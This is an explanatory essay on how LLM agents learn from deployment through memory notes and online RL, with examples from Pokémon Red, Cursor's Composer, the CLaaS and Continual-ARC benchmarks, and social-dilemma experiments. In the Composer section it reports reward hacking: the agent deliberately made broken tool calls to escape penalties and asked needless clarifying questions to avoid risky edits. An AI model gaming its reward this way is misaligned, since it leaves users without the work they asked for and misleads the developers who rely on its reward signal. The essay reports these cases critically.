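Anthropic gives a clear example of this feedback in *The components of agent memory* (2026), its research on what Claude agents should store and how they can correct it. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the run in detail. Claude was playing the video game *Pokémon Red* and had to cross a cave system from west to east. It had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed. It fell from the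 same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

The researchers then ran a process that Anthropic calls dreaming, in which a model reviews an agent's records between sessions. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, Claude went back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. According to 杨, dreaming can also organise notes into linked pages, fill in gaps and select which memories to load at the start of every session.

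However, an agent can use a log to correct a mistake only if the log contains evidence against it. The game log did, because it showed where the building was. But if the seller has accepted 50 every week, its transcripts contain no test of a higher price, so reviewing them cannot reveal that the buyer would have paid 58. To find out, the seller has to ask for more and risk losing a deal.

Many memory tests leave out this feedback because every agent answers questions about the same fixed history. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* criticises these offline tests for hiding how memories consolidate and fade over time. Such tests also can't show an agent acting on a bad note and collecting worse evidence as a result.

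### Wiping the memory to measure learning

In Anthropic's best-known comparison, two Claude models each played about 10,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*. Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, wrote 413 files containing almost a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files (nine according to two Chinese reports) and won four badges. Qubit adds that the older model's notes quickly went out of date, and that the model once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 mostly saved information it could not get from the screen later, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out.

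This doesn't show that better notes caused the better result, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might have won more badges with no notes at all. Thomas also points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic compared only one game per model.

A better test compares an agent with itself. Researchers run the same model on the same sequence of tasks twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped after every task. The learning gain is

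gain = average score with memory kept − average score with memory wiped

An agent whose memory is wiped between tasks can still learn within a task, but it can't carry anything into the next one. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* uses the difference between keeping and wiping memory to measure how much a system learns from experience. Its tasks share some hidden structure that an agent can discover, such as the layout of a database or an opponent's strategy.

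IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* gives Anthropic's results on the benchmark's database questions:

| Model | With memory | Without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.189 |

Memory clearly helped both models. Sonnet scored slightly lower than Opus overall but gained slightly more from memory, so a high score alone is a poor measure of learning. These are the developer's own results, and the database did not adapt to the agent.

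The same control works for the seller: a researcher could run the seller for many weeks with its notes, and again with the notes deleted each week, against a buyer whose policy stays fixed. With the odds assumed above, the expected gain from keeping the notes is 3. But individual negotiations vary so much that chance would typically shift the measured gain by a little over 2 with ten weeks in each condition, and by about 1 with fifty. A few successful meetings with memory are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned.

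### What agents keep when the choice is theirs

Continual-ARC, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests memory with small grid puzzles that come back after a gap. A returning puzzle follows the same rule as before but has a new input, so it helps to have saved the method rather than the answer. Each wrong answer or extra demonstration uses one unit from a budget of sixteen, and failing to solve the puzzle uses all sixteen. An agent that remembers the method should use fewer units the second time.

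*Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It is a blog post by an AI agent summarising a benchmark paper, so its figures deserve some caution. The researchers tested three harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, all with GPT-6 Luna. With their standard memory settings, the harnesses saved almost nothing. One never created its long-term store in 600 sessions, and another never moved anything into lasting memory.

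The third harness, hermes-agent, loaded a saved skill on nearly every return, but its skills contained general advice that didn't reduce spending. It solved the puzzle on 52% of the 46 returns where the retrieved text named the puzzle, compared with 81% of the other 129. The notes may not have caused this difference, since an agent might write more about puzzles it finds hard. Still, memory seems to have displaced some of the work. At the lowest effort setting, the harness ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on and 15.4 times with memory off.

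Besides wiping an agent's memory after each task, researchers could turn its memory system off altogether. An agent whose notes are wiped still spends effort writing them, so wiping measures only the value of the stored content. Turning the system off also shows how much effort it takes to run.

The researchers then told the same harnesses to save one program per puzzle, check it against the demonstrations and reuse it. All three improved, saving between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved. On new inputs for puzzles they had already seen, they scored between 0.62 and 0.72, compared with between 0.07 and 0.42 when told to store whatever might help later. The model could use a good memory, but it often failed to identify what was worth storing.

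This remedy would be harder to apply in bargaining. An agent can test a program by checking whether it reproduces the demonstrations, but it can't use one deal to test a theory about why the buyer paid in the same way. The closest equivalent would be to record the evidence for each rule, such as "seen once", and update it after every meeting.

Instructions also have to suit the model. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that more explicit guidance raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment, but that stronger models often managed memory better with only broad goals. 杨 adds that telling models to record only their failures reduced the benefit of memory.

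### When a stored lesson fails to help

A correct note has no effect if it never reaches the prompt. Lorica describes one harness that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six memory entries before receiving the task. When a puzzle returned and its rule was available, the rule appeared in the prompt only 40 out of 154 times (26%). At that rate, the seller's note about bluffing would be worth about 0.8 a week instead of 3.

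Loading every note would avoid the problem only while the store is small. 杨 reports that too much preloaded memory uses up the context and makes models worse at following instructions. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents likewise became worse at tasks they had already solved, simply because they had been offered more tools, skills or helper agents. Organising the material can help with some questions. Lorica notes that in one test on company mergers, answers that drew on linked summary pages met 87% of the grading criteria, compared with 73% for searching the documents directly. But search alone works well when the answer is in a single document, and maintaining the summary pages takes computing power.

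A note can also reach the prompt after it has stopped being true. Suppose the buyer learns from its own notes and now pays 58 only 20% of the time when the seller holds. Holding earns the seller just 3 on average, while accepting 50 still earns 7. The average earnings become

without the note: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8

with the note: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4

The seller now does worse than it would with no memory. The note helps only while the buyer gives in more than 7/15 of the time, or about 47%. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment with a similar outcome: after facts changed, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Replacing old notes reduces this risk, but the seller must first notice that the buyer has changed, and it may lose several deals before it does.

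Notes can be very specific to one partner, and people can read and correct them. In Anthropic's product, several agents can share one store, so a note from one seller could change how all of a company's sellers treat the same buyer. However, Lorica reports that when several agents updated one table of contract terms at the same time, only 41 of 57 required facts survived. Rebuilding the store with a separate page for each contract recovered all 57.

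Lessons about one partner are less certain to help with another. *ArcMemo* (2025) split solutions to earlier puzzles into separate, general concepts that a model could recombine, which raised the model's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark from 55.17 to 59.33. In Continual-ARC, by contrast, Foma reports that no harness improved on new kinds of puzzles, even with exact instructions on what to save, although a model whose weights the researchers had trained did improve. A seller with detailed notes on one buyer may therefore have little advantage with a new buyer.

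## How can data from deployment change the model itself?

A developer can also use experience from deployment to update the model's weights, through continual fine-tuning or online RL. The model then behaves differently even when its context is empty, and what it learned is not stored in a note that a person can read or correct.

### From a user's reaction to new weights

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of online RL in two of its products. The simpler one is Cursor Tab, the code-completion system mentioned earlier, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the system on users' responses to its suggestions.

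Training on deployment data starts with a log of what the model saw, what it suggested and whether the user accepted the suggestion. An agent that takes many steps needs a fuller log. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists the context of each step, the outcome of each action, delayed rewards and the versions of the tools the agent used. Without the tool versions, a trainer might penalise the model for a failure that a faulty tool caused.

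The developer then has to turn each reaction into a number. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The choice of metric matters a great deal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that maximising acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also counts how many suggested characters stay in the code.

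The update uses a policy gradient, a method that makes actions that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. Before release, the developer runs the new version on a fixed set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. Users' reactions to the released version then become the next batch of data.

Jain reports that the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones.

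### Why old data can push the model the wrong way

Data is on-policy if it was produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. To see why this matters, suppose the seller from the weekly negotiation holds at 58 with probability h and otherwise accepts 50. As before, holding earns 12 on average and accepting earns 7, so the seller's average earnings rise with h at a rate of 12 − 7 = 5.

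A basic policy gradient estimates this rate from the log. Each hold counts as its reward divided by h, and each acceptance counts as minus its reward divided by 1 − h. If the seller currently holds 60% of the time and the data is fresh, the estimate is correct:

0.6 × 12/0.6 − 0.4 × 7/0.4 = 5

Now suppose the log comes from an older version that held only 30% of the time. The same calculation gives

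0.3 × 12/0.6 − 0.7 × 7/0.4 = −6.25

The old log contains too many acceptances, so the update makes the seller hold less often even though holding earns more. A trainer can correct this by multiplying each record by the current probability of its action divided by the old probability. Each hold then counts double and each acceptance counts four-sevenths, which returns the estimate to 5. But as the current version of the model becomes more different from the old one, some of these multipliers become very large, and a few records can dominate the update.

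That correction accounts only for changes in the seller's behavior. If the buyer has meanwhile learned to give in 20% of the time instead of 80%, holding earns 3 on average and the true rate is 3 − 7 = −4. The corrected log still gives +5 because its rewards reflect the buyer's earlier behavior. A learner facing another learner therefore has reason to use recent data even after reweighting its own actions.

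### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of its reinforcement learning takes place before release. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes large-scale training that closely imitates the real Cursor environment. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that they also train on live use because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer.

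Each cycle of Cursor's method collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs its test suites on the result. It releases the new version if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data is fully or almost fully on-policy. Even then, Jackson and colleagues say, the reward signal is noisy and they need large batches to see progress.

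They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, though the first two are small. They are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or error margins.

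Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One was to deliberately make a broken tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had been discarding any example with an incorrect tool call, so these examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping them in the data as negative examples.

The other exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Asking is useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

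Both exploits depend on an option that carries no penalty. Cursor Tab's reward has one too, since showing nothing earns 0. But its designers want the model to stay silent when it is unsure, whereas a coding agent should not skip every hard task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't done, and each exploit then shows developers what to fix. This is true of failures that affect the reward, but the broken tool calls did not, because Cursor was discarding the examples that would have revealed them. Avoiding risky edits might even raise the share of edits that persist, one of the measures in the A/B test. Simulated training has the same problem. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor found that training on far more synthetic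 tasks made the later model more prone to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

### If the counterpart were also a learner

Composer adapts to people, who may phrase requests differently as they get used to it. But they mostly want working code, which is what the reward is meant to measure. By contrast, a buyer agent negotiates for a lower price, which reduces the seller's reward.

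This would make an A/B test much less reliable. Suppose a developer spends a week testing a seller that always holds at 58 against one that always accepts 50. The buyers still give in 80% of the time, so the new version earns 12 per negotiation and the old one earns 7. The developer then releases the new version everywhere. Over the next month, the buyers record its habit in their notes and start walking away, so its earnings fall to 3 per negotiation, even though the test correctly measured how the buyers behaved that week.

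The new seller would keep passing a regression suite of stored buyers, since stored buyers don't learn. Keeping some old sellers in service as a comparison group would help, but if the same buyers deal with both versions, what they learn from one changes how they treat the other. A buyer could also choose its moves to steer the seller's updates.

### Training without a numerical reward

Cursor can watch what users do with its suggestions, but many agents get only text back, such as an error message or a refusal. The company that trains the model also often has no access to the environment where the agent works. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation that needs no numerical reward.

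The model first reads records of its own attempts and extracts general lessons from them, much as an agent does in reflection. The next stage trains the model to behave without the lessons as it would with them. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, has the lessons in its context, and the student does not. The student writes a response y to a situation x, and training reduces the gap between the two models' odds for each token:

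gap = Σ π(token | x, y so far) · log [π(token | x, y so far) / π_teacher(token | lessons, x, y so far)]

The sum is over the possible next tokens. The gap is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose a seller could only hold or accept, and it held 30% of the time without its note and 90% of the time with it. The gap would start at 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03, using natural logarithms. Training moves the 30% towards 90%, after which the seller no longer needs the note. The developer then releases the new model, collects new records with it and repeats both stages.

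Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes in it, and in Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target. These are the success rates after the first round of Sokoban, using a model with 4 billion weights:

| Experience used | Placed in context | Trained into weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | – |
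| Raw records of play | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Extracted lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Training on raw records barely helped, so the model's gains came from working out what the records meant. Success rates kept rising in later rounds.

A model also improved more when trained on its own lessons than on a stronger model's. In Frozen Lake, the score of a model with 1.7 billion weights rose from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on lessons from its own play, but only to 22.7% with lessons from the 4-billion-weight model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's lessons may describe strategies that the smaller one can't carry out.

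These are tiny games with fixed rules, so a lesson about a hole in the ice stays true, but a lesson about a buyer may stop being true if the buyer changes. If the seller has already learned from its notes to hold at 58, deleting the note is quick, but the habit remains in the weights until another round of training removes it.

### Learning from a conversation that happens only once

Many RL methods for LLMs have the model attempt the same task several times, then reinforce the attempts that did better than the group's average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common example. A deployed seller agent can't use it in this form because it can't repeat the same week with the same buyer.

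*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that learns from single attempts. The system is designed to sit behind the ordinary interface through which an agent calls its model. Each finished interaction and its reward go into a store called a replay buffer. A training process samples from the buffer and updates a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model while the original weights stay fixed. The server then loads the updated adapter while the agent keeps running.

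The buffer lets the system use each interaction in several updates, which helps when data is scarce but also means training on older data. CLaaS reweights the old records as described above and limits how far any one record can move the policy. With one of the training methods, results improved as Fallah and colleagues raised the limit on how long records could stay in the buffer to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

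Their test is closer to co-adaptation than the grid games. The agent had to keep following a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and the attacker's messages adapted as the agent improved. Before any training, the attacker reduced the agent's rate of compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. The agent, which used Qwen3-8B, then learned from 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Final success is the average over all five groups, and forgetting measures how far performance on earlier groups fell from its best level:

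| Method | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Past examples in context | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The last three rows are different rules for updating weights. PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from the reward for each interaction. SDPO uses self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees feedback on the attempt and acts as teacher. The model being trained gets guidance on every token instead of a single score, which probably explains much of SDPO's advantage.

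The result shows that a model can learn from a few dozen conversations with an opponent that responds to its progress. It doesn't establish a closed loop as defined earlier, because that would also require the attacker to carry lasting changes from one scenario to the next. The agent also had a program that could check whether it had followed its rules, whereas a seller in bargaining can measure the price it got but not the price it could have got.

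### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed RL systems should keep learning for as long as they run. They limit this claim to what they call measurable deployment, where a system still receives a trustworthy reward after release but can't represent or find the best policy for everything it will meet. A program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, but for most systems, four kinds of change will gradually make a fixed policy worse: the system's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people change its goals, and situations arise that its training never covered.

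Of these, the first leads to co-adaptation. Behdin and colleagues mention markets that respond to automated trading strategies, and they discuss the ride-hailing company Lyft at length. In 2021, Lyft began using online RL to match drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft tested it by alternating between policies over time. This method suits a system in which a decision about one rider affects the others. It might also suit a market of learning buyers, provided that the buyers forget quickly enough between periods.

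One objection is that training on new data can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The evidence so far suggests that how much a model forgets depends on the training method. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on its own responses kept nearly all of its ability to follow general instructions, while one trained on the teacher's responses steadily lost some of it. But the experiment used one test of general ability after two short rounds of training, and a commercial model would go through hundreds of rounds.

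Training can also become unstable. In the CLaaS experiment, a poorly chosen buffer age was enough to make training collapse, and nobody can be sure of picking a good value in advance for a partner whose behaviour will change. Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring the system constantly and keeping a fallback policy ready.

They also address the objection that a fixed policy is safer because its developers can test it thoroughly. They answer that a fixed policy becomes less safe as conditions drift from those it was tested in, and that people then have to intervene, which carries its own risks. This shows that frozen systems need maintenance, but not that frequent automatic updates are the safest way to provide it, because each update creates a version that nobody has tested for long. With a new version every five hours, more than thirty newer versions would exist by the time a week-long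 evaluation finished.

Behdin and colleagues don't discuss rights over the data. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes marking each record in the log to show whether the system may learn from it. Permission is especially tricky when agents deal with each other, since the seller's log also contains the buyer's messages. A buyer's company might accept that the seller keeps a transcript of their deal but object if the seller's developer uses it to train a model that bargains with the buyer's competitors.

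### Context, weights or both

Developers can combine training with stored experience, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) directly compares what each contributes. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a set of everyday apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The tasks within each environment had something in common that the agent could discover. The agent attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before it could learn from them.

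They tested 14 ways of adapting. The best method that used context alone replayed one successful attempt from each earlier task until the space ran out. These are the success rates for that method, for GRPO and for the two together:

| Environment | No learning | GRPO only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Everyday apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
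| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. Adding GRPO raised the average by another 2.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages, but it also raised the average with the other three context methods. Adding SDPO helped with two of the four context methods and hurt with the other two, so combining weight training with context learning doesn't always help.

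The agents' logs suggest why the combination can help. With past attempts in context, agents spent less time looking up things they already knew, but they also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any test queries. Adding GRPO restored most of these checks but not the unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the checks caused the higher scores.

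In the CLaaS experiment, by contrast, past examples in context didn't help at all, and training the weights helped a great deal. The kind of task may explain the different results. A database's layout stays the same, so old records remain a good guide, but old examples become misleading once an attacker changes its approach. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also differ in their models, their rewards and how they filled the context. Bargaining agents would be a useful test, since an agent that skips a check could be assuming that a buyer hasn't changed since last month.

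### One learner or thousands

Data from all of Composer's users trains the same weights. If a company trained a seller agent this way on its negotiations with 10,000 buyer agents, each buyer would supply about 0.01% of the data. If one buyer changed its tactics, the seller would barely change, although the seller's next version would affect that buyer as much as any other. The seller would be adapting to the buyers as a group, so in practice there would be no closed loop between it and any single buyer.

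Buyers as a group can still change the seller's behaviour suddenly. Suppose 60% of buyers always give in when the seller holds at 58, the rest always leave, and the seller can't tell them apart from the conversation. Holding earns 0.6 × 15 = 9 on average and accepting 50 earns 7, so training pushes the shared seller towards holding with everyone. If the share that gives in falls to 40%, holding earns only 6, and training pushes the seller back towards accepting 50 from everyone, including buyers whose behaviour never changed. Buyers that all run on one frequently updated model could change together and cause this reversal, in which case the 10,000 negotiations would effectively be between two learners.

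The alternative is to train a separate learner for each customer or user. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on users' replies. A reply may show whether the agent's last response was good, and sometimes how it should have responded. *LOCAL* (2026) trains on the user's own device, with different adapters for different roles, preferences or tasks. The software must send each request to the right adapter and never answer with one that is only partly updated. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations.

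With a separate adapter for each buyer, the seller in the example could hold firm with the 60% that give in and accept 50 from the others, earning 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 7 = 11.8 on average instead of 9. Each adapter would also respond directly to changes in its own buyer, so 10,000 pairs of buyers and adapted sellers could each co-adapt differently. A weakness that one buyer found in its seller might not exist in the other sellers, unless it came from the shared base model.

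These loops would be slow if the agents met only once a week. Each adapter would have 52 negotiations a year to learn from, and Cursor has far more data but still needs large batches. CLaaS learned from 100 scenarios, but it had a clear reward for each one. An agent that negotiates weekly would probably adapt to an individual buyer through notes long before it did so through an adapter. Separate weights are more likely to matter for agents that deal with each other hundreds of times a day.

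The buyer and the seller might also be customers of the same AI company, which trains one model on the records of both. Each update would then change both sides of the negotiation, as in self-play. The co-adaptation test described earlier, which freezes one agent and checks whether the other still learns the same things, would require giving each side its own copy of the weights.

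## What happens when LLM agents that remember meet the same partners again?

Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by keeping the models' weights fixed and varying only how much of their shared past the agents see. If behaviour changes, the agents may be adapting to their partners, or they may be reacting to the text in the prompt regardless of who caused it. The experiments below differ in how well they separate these two explanations.

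### Longer records and less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates.

| Game | What cooperating means | Each player's reward if all cooperate | Each player's reward in the one-round equilibrium |
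|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Not taking advantage of the other player | 200 | 100 |
| Public goods game | Paying 1 point into a pool that grows by half and goes equally to all three players | 1.5 | 1 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Making the highest of four claims, although the lower claimant gets a bonus | 5 | 2 |
| Trust game | Trusting the other player | 10 | 4 |

The agents played the same partners for up to 500 rounds. Before each move, an agent saw the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues prompted it to maximise its long-run total and told it that the chance of another round was 99%. All players in a game were copies of the same model, and every combination was run three times.

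In theory, tit for tat can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a memory of only one round, because the chance of another round is far above the one half that these payoffs require. More memory isn't needed, but it isn't necessarily harmful.

In practice, it often did. These are the percentages of cooperative moves in five of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
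|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Liu and colleagues found that longer records reduced cooperation in 18 combinations, an effect they call the memory curse. The size of the drop varied greatly among them, with cooperation falling by more than 70 points for GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma and by 3 points for Mistral-7B in the trust game.

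Most of the other ten combinations had low cooperation when agents saw no history. From two rounds upwards, nine of them stayed above 95%, and the tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, dipped to 90.2% at ten rounds. The paper describes all ten as keeping cooperation at 95% or above at every record length, which doesn't quite match its own results.

Five of the ten are in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was almost exactly 100% at every length from one round upwards. An 80-round record of such a game contains hardly any defections, which may be why a long memory does no harm there. These results therefore can't show whether the model would forgive a defection.

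A defection stays visible to an agent for as many rounds as its record covers. Suppose two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds and never retaliate. A two-round record contains four moves, so it is free of defections with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. An 80-round record contains 160 moves and is free of defections only 20% of the time. Agents with long records therefore usually have a defection to retaliate against, and their retaliation adds more.

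Liu and colleagues quote reasoning from Gemma-3-12B that fits this account. With two rounds visible in the trust game, it tried to end mutual defection by cooperating. With 80 rounds visible, it decided in round 256 to keep defecting because the other player's defection was "unwavering". The other player was a copy of the same model with the same history. Each treated the other's behavior as fixed, like the naive learners described earlier, although either might have responded to a change.

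The prompt stated how many past rounds an agent could see, and this statement alone seems to explain part of the difference between no history and some history. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in only 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw no history, but its average reward was exactly 200 when it could see at least one past round. A single round of mutual defection would have lowered that average, so the copies must have cooperated from the first move, when there was no history to see in either condition.

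### Is it the length, the content or the reasoning?

Liu and colleagues first looked for a cause by counting words about the future, such as "reputation", and words about past patterns or risk, such as "betray", in about 378,000 passages of the agents' reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, words about the future made up about half of the counted words in the ten cooperative combinations and about a third in the other 18.

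With 80 rounds on record, GPT-OSS-20B used fewer than half as many cooperative words as with two, but about the same number of defensive ones. The drop in cooperative words might explain the decline in cooperation, or it might result from it, since an agent whose partner keeps defecting has little cooperation to write about.

To test the direction of cause, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages from the public goods game that they had selected for looking ahead. They then compared the model with and without the adapter, using 80-round records:

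| Game | Original model | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The training clearly changed behaviour, but 98% of the passages that passed the filter for forward-looking style ended in a cooperative move, so the adapter may have taught the model to cooperate rather than to think ahead. In the paper's appendix prompts, the cooperative move is also labelled A0 in the training game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, although the main text gives different labels for the prisoner's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma is a better test because A0 is the least cooperative claim there, and cooperation still rose greatly. In some runs at other record lengths, however, cooperation broke down and the agents undercut each other.

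A model that cooperates nearly all the time could be easy to exploit. Games between copies of the trained model can't show whether it still punishes a partner that keeps defecting.

The next experiment kept the length of the record fixed and changed its content. In the trust game, agents always saw 80 rounds, but the researchers replaced the oldest ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column below shows the result when only the two most recent rounds were real. The middle column is from the main experiment, in which agents saw only the two most recent rounds.

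| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

A long prompt does not in itself prevent cooperation. Every model cooperated more when given a long, friendly record than when given a short one. The effect weakened as the researchers restored real rounds to the record, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 11.6% of the time.

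This is strong evidence that the content of the record drives behaviour, but weak evidence that agents adapt to a partner, because the 78 rounds they responded to never took place. In an ordinary game, the partner's moves determine what is in the record, so an agent that responds to the record can adapt to its partner. But anyone who can edit the record can also change how the agent treats its partner.

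Liu and colleagues also asked the agents to give only their move, without written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the memory curse, perhaps because agents list past defections when they reason.

That conclusion holds for some models more than others. For each model, the paper highlights the game in which reasoning did the most harm. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B never contributed without reasoning and contributed 53.0% of the time with it. The GPT-OSS models also still declined when reasoning was removed. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6% with two rounds visible to 1.6% with 80.

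Without reasoning, Gemma contributed to the public good 79.2% of the time with three rounds visible and 0.0% at every other length tested. With reasoning, it contributed 71.0% of the time at three rounds. Several other models show the same odd pattern at that length, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

### When only one player has a long memory

Copies with the same memory tend to retaliate in the same way, so their cooperation can collapse even if neither would behave badly with a more forgiving partner. Liu and colleagues therefore also paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, which comes closer to testing whether one agent's memory affects the other's behaviour.

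In the trust game, the agent with the longer memory always cooperated less than its partner. For Llama-4-Scout-17B the figures were 4.2% and 32.3%. The short-memory agent also behaved differently from the way it did with a partner like itself:

| Model | Short-memory agent's cooperation with a short-memory partner | With a long-memory partner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 22.3% |
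| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2% | 32.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 40.7% |

In four of the five models, changing one agent's memory made the other cooperate less, even though the second agent's own settings stayed the same, so it must have been responding to its partner's moves. In every model except Mistral-7B, the long-memory agent in turn cooperated more than it did with another long-memory agent. Each agent therefore influenced the other, as a closed loop requires. But it is doubtful that both agents learned anything lasting, since one of them forgot everything after two rounds.

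Results were less consistent in groups of three, where long-memory agents didn't always reduce the others' cooperation. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's lone short-memory agent contributed 37.7% of the time, while its two long-memory partners contributed 5.0% of the time. But Llama-4-Scout-17B agents contributed more in mixed groups, whether one or two of the three had long memories, than in a group with only short memories.

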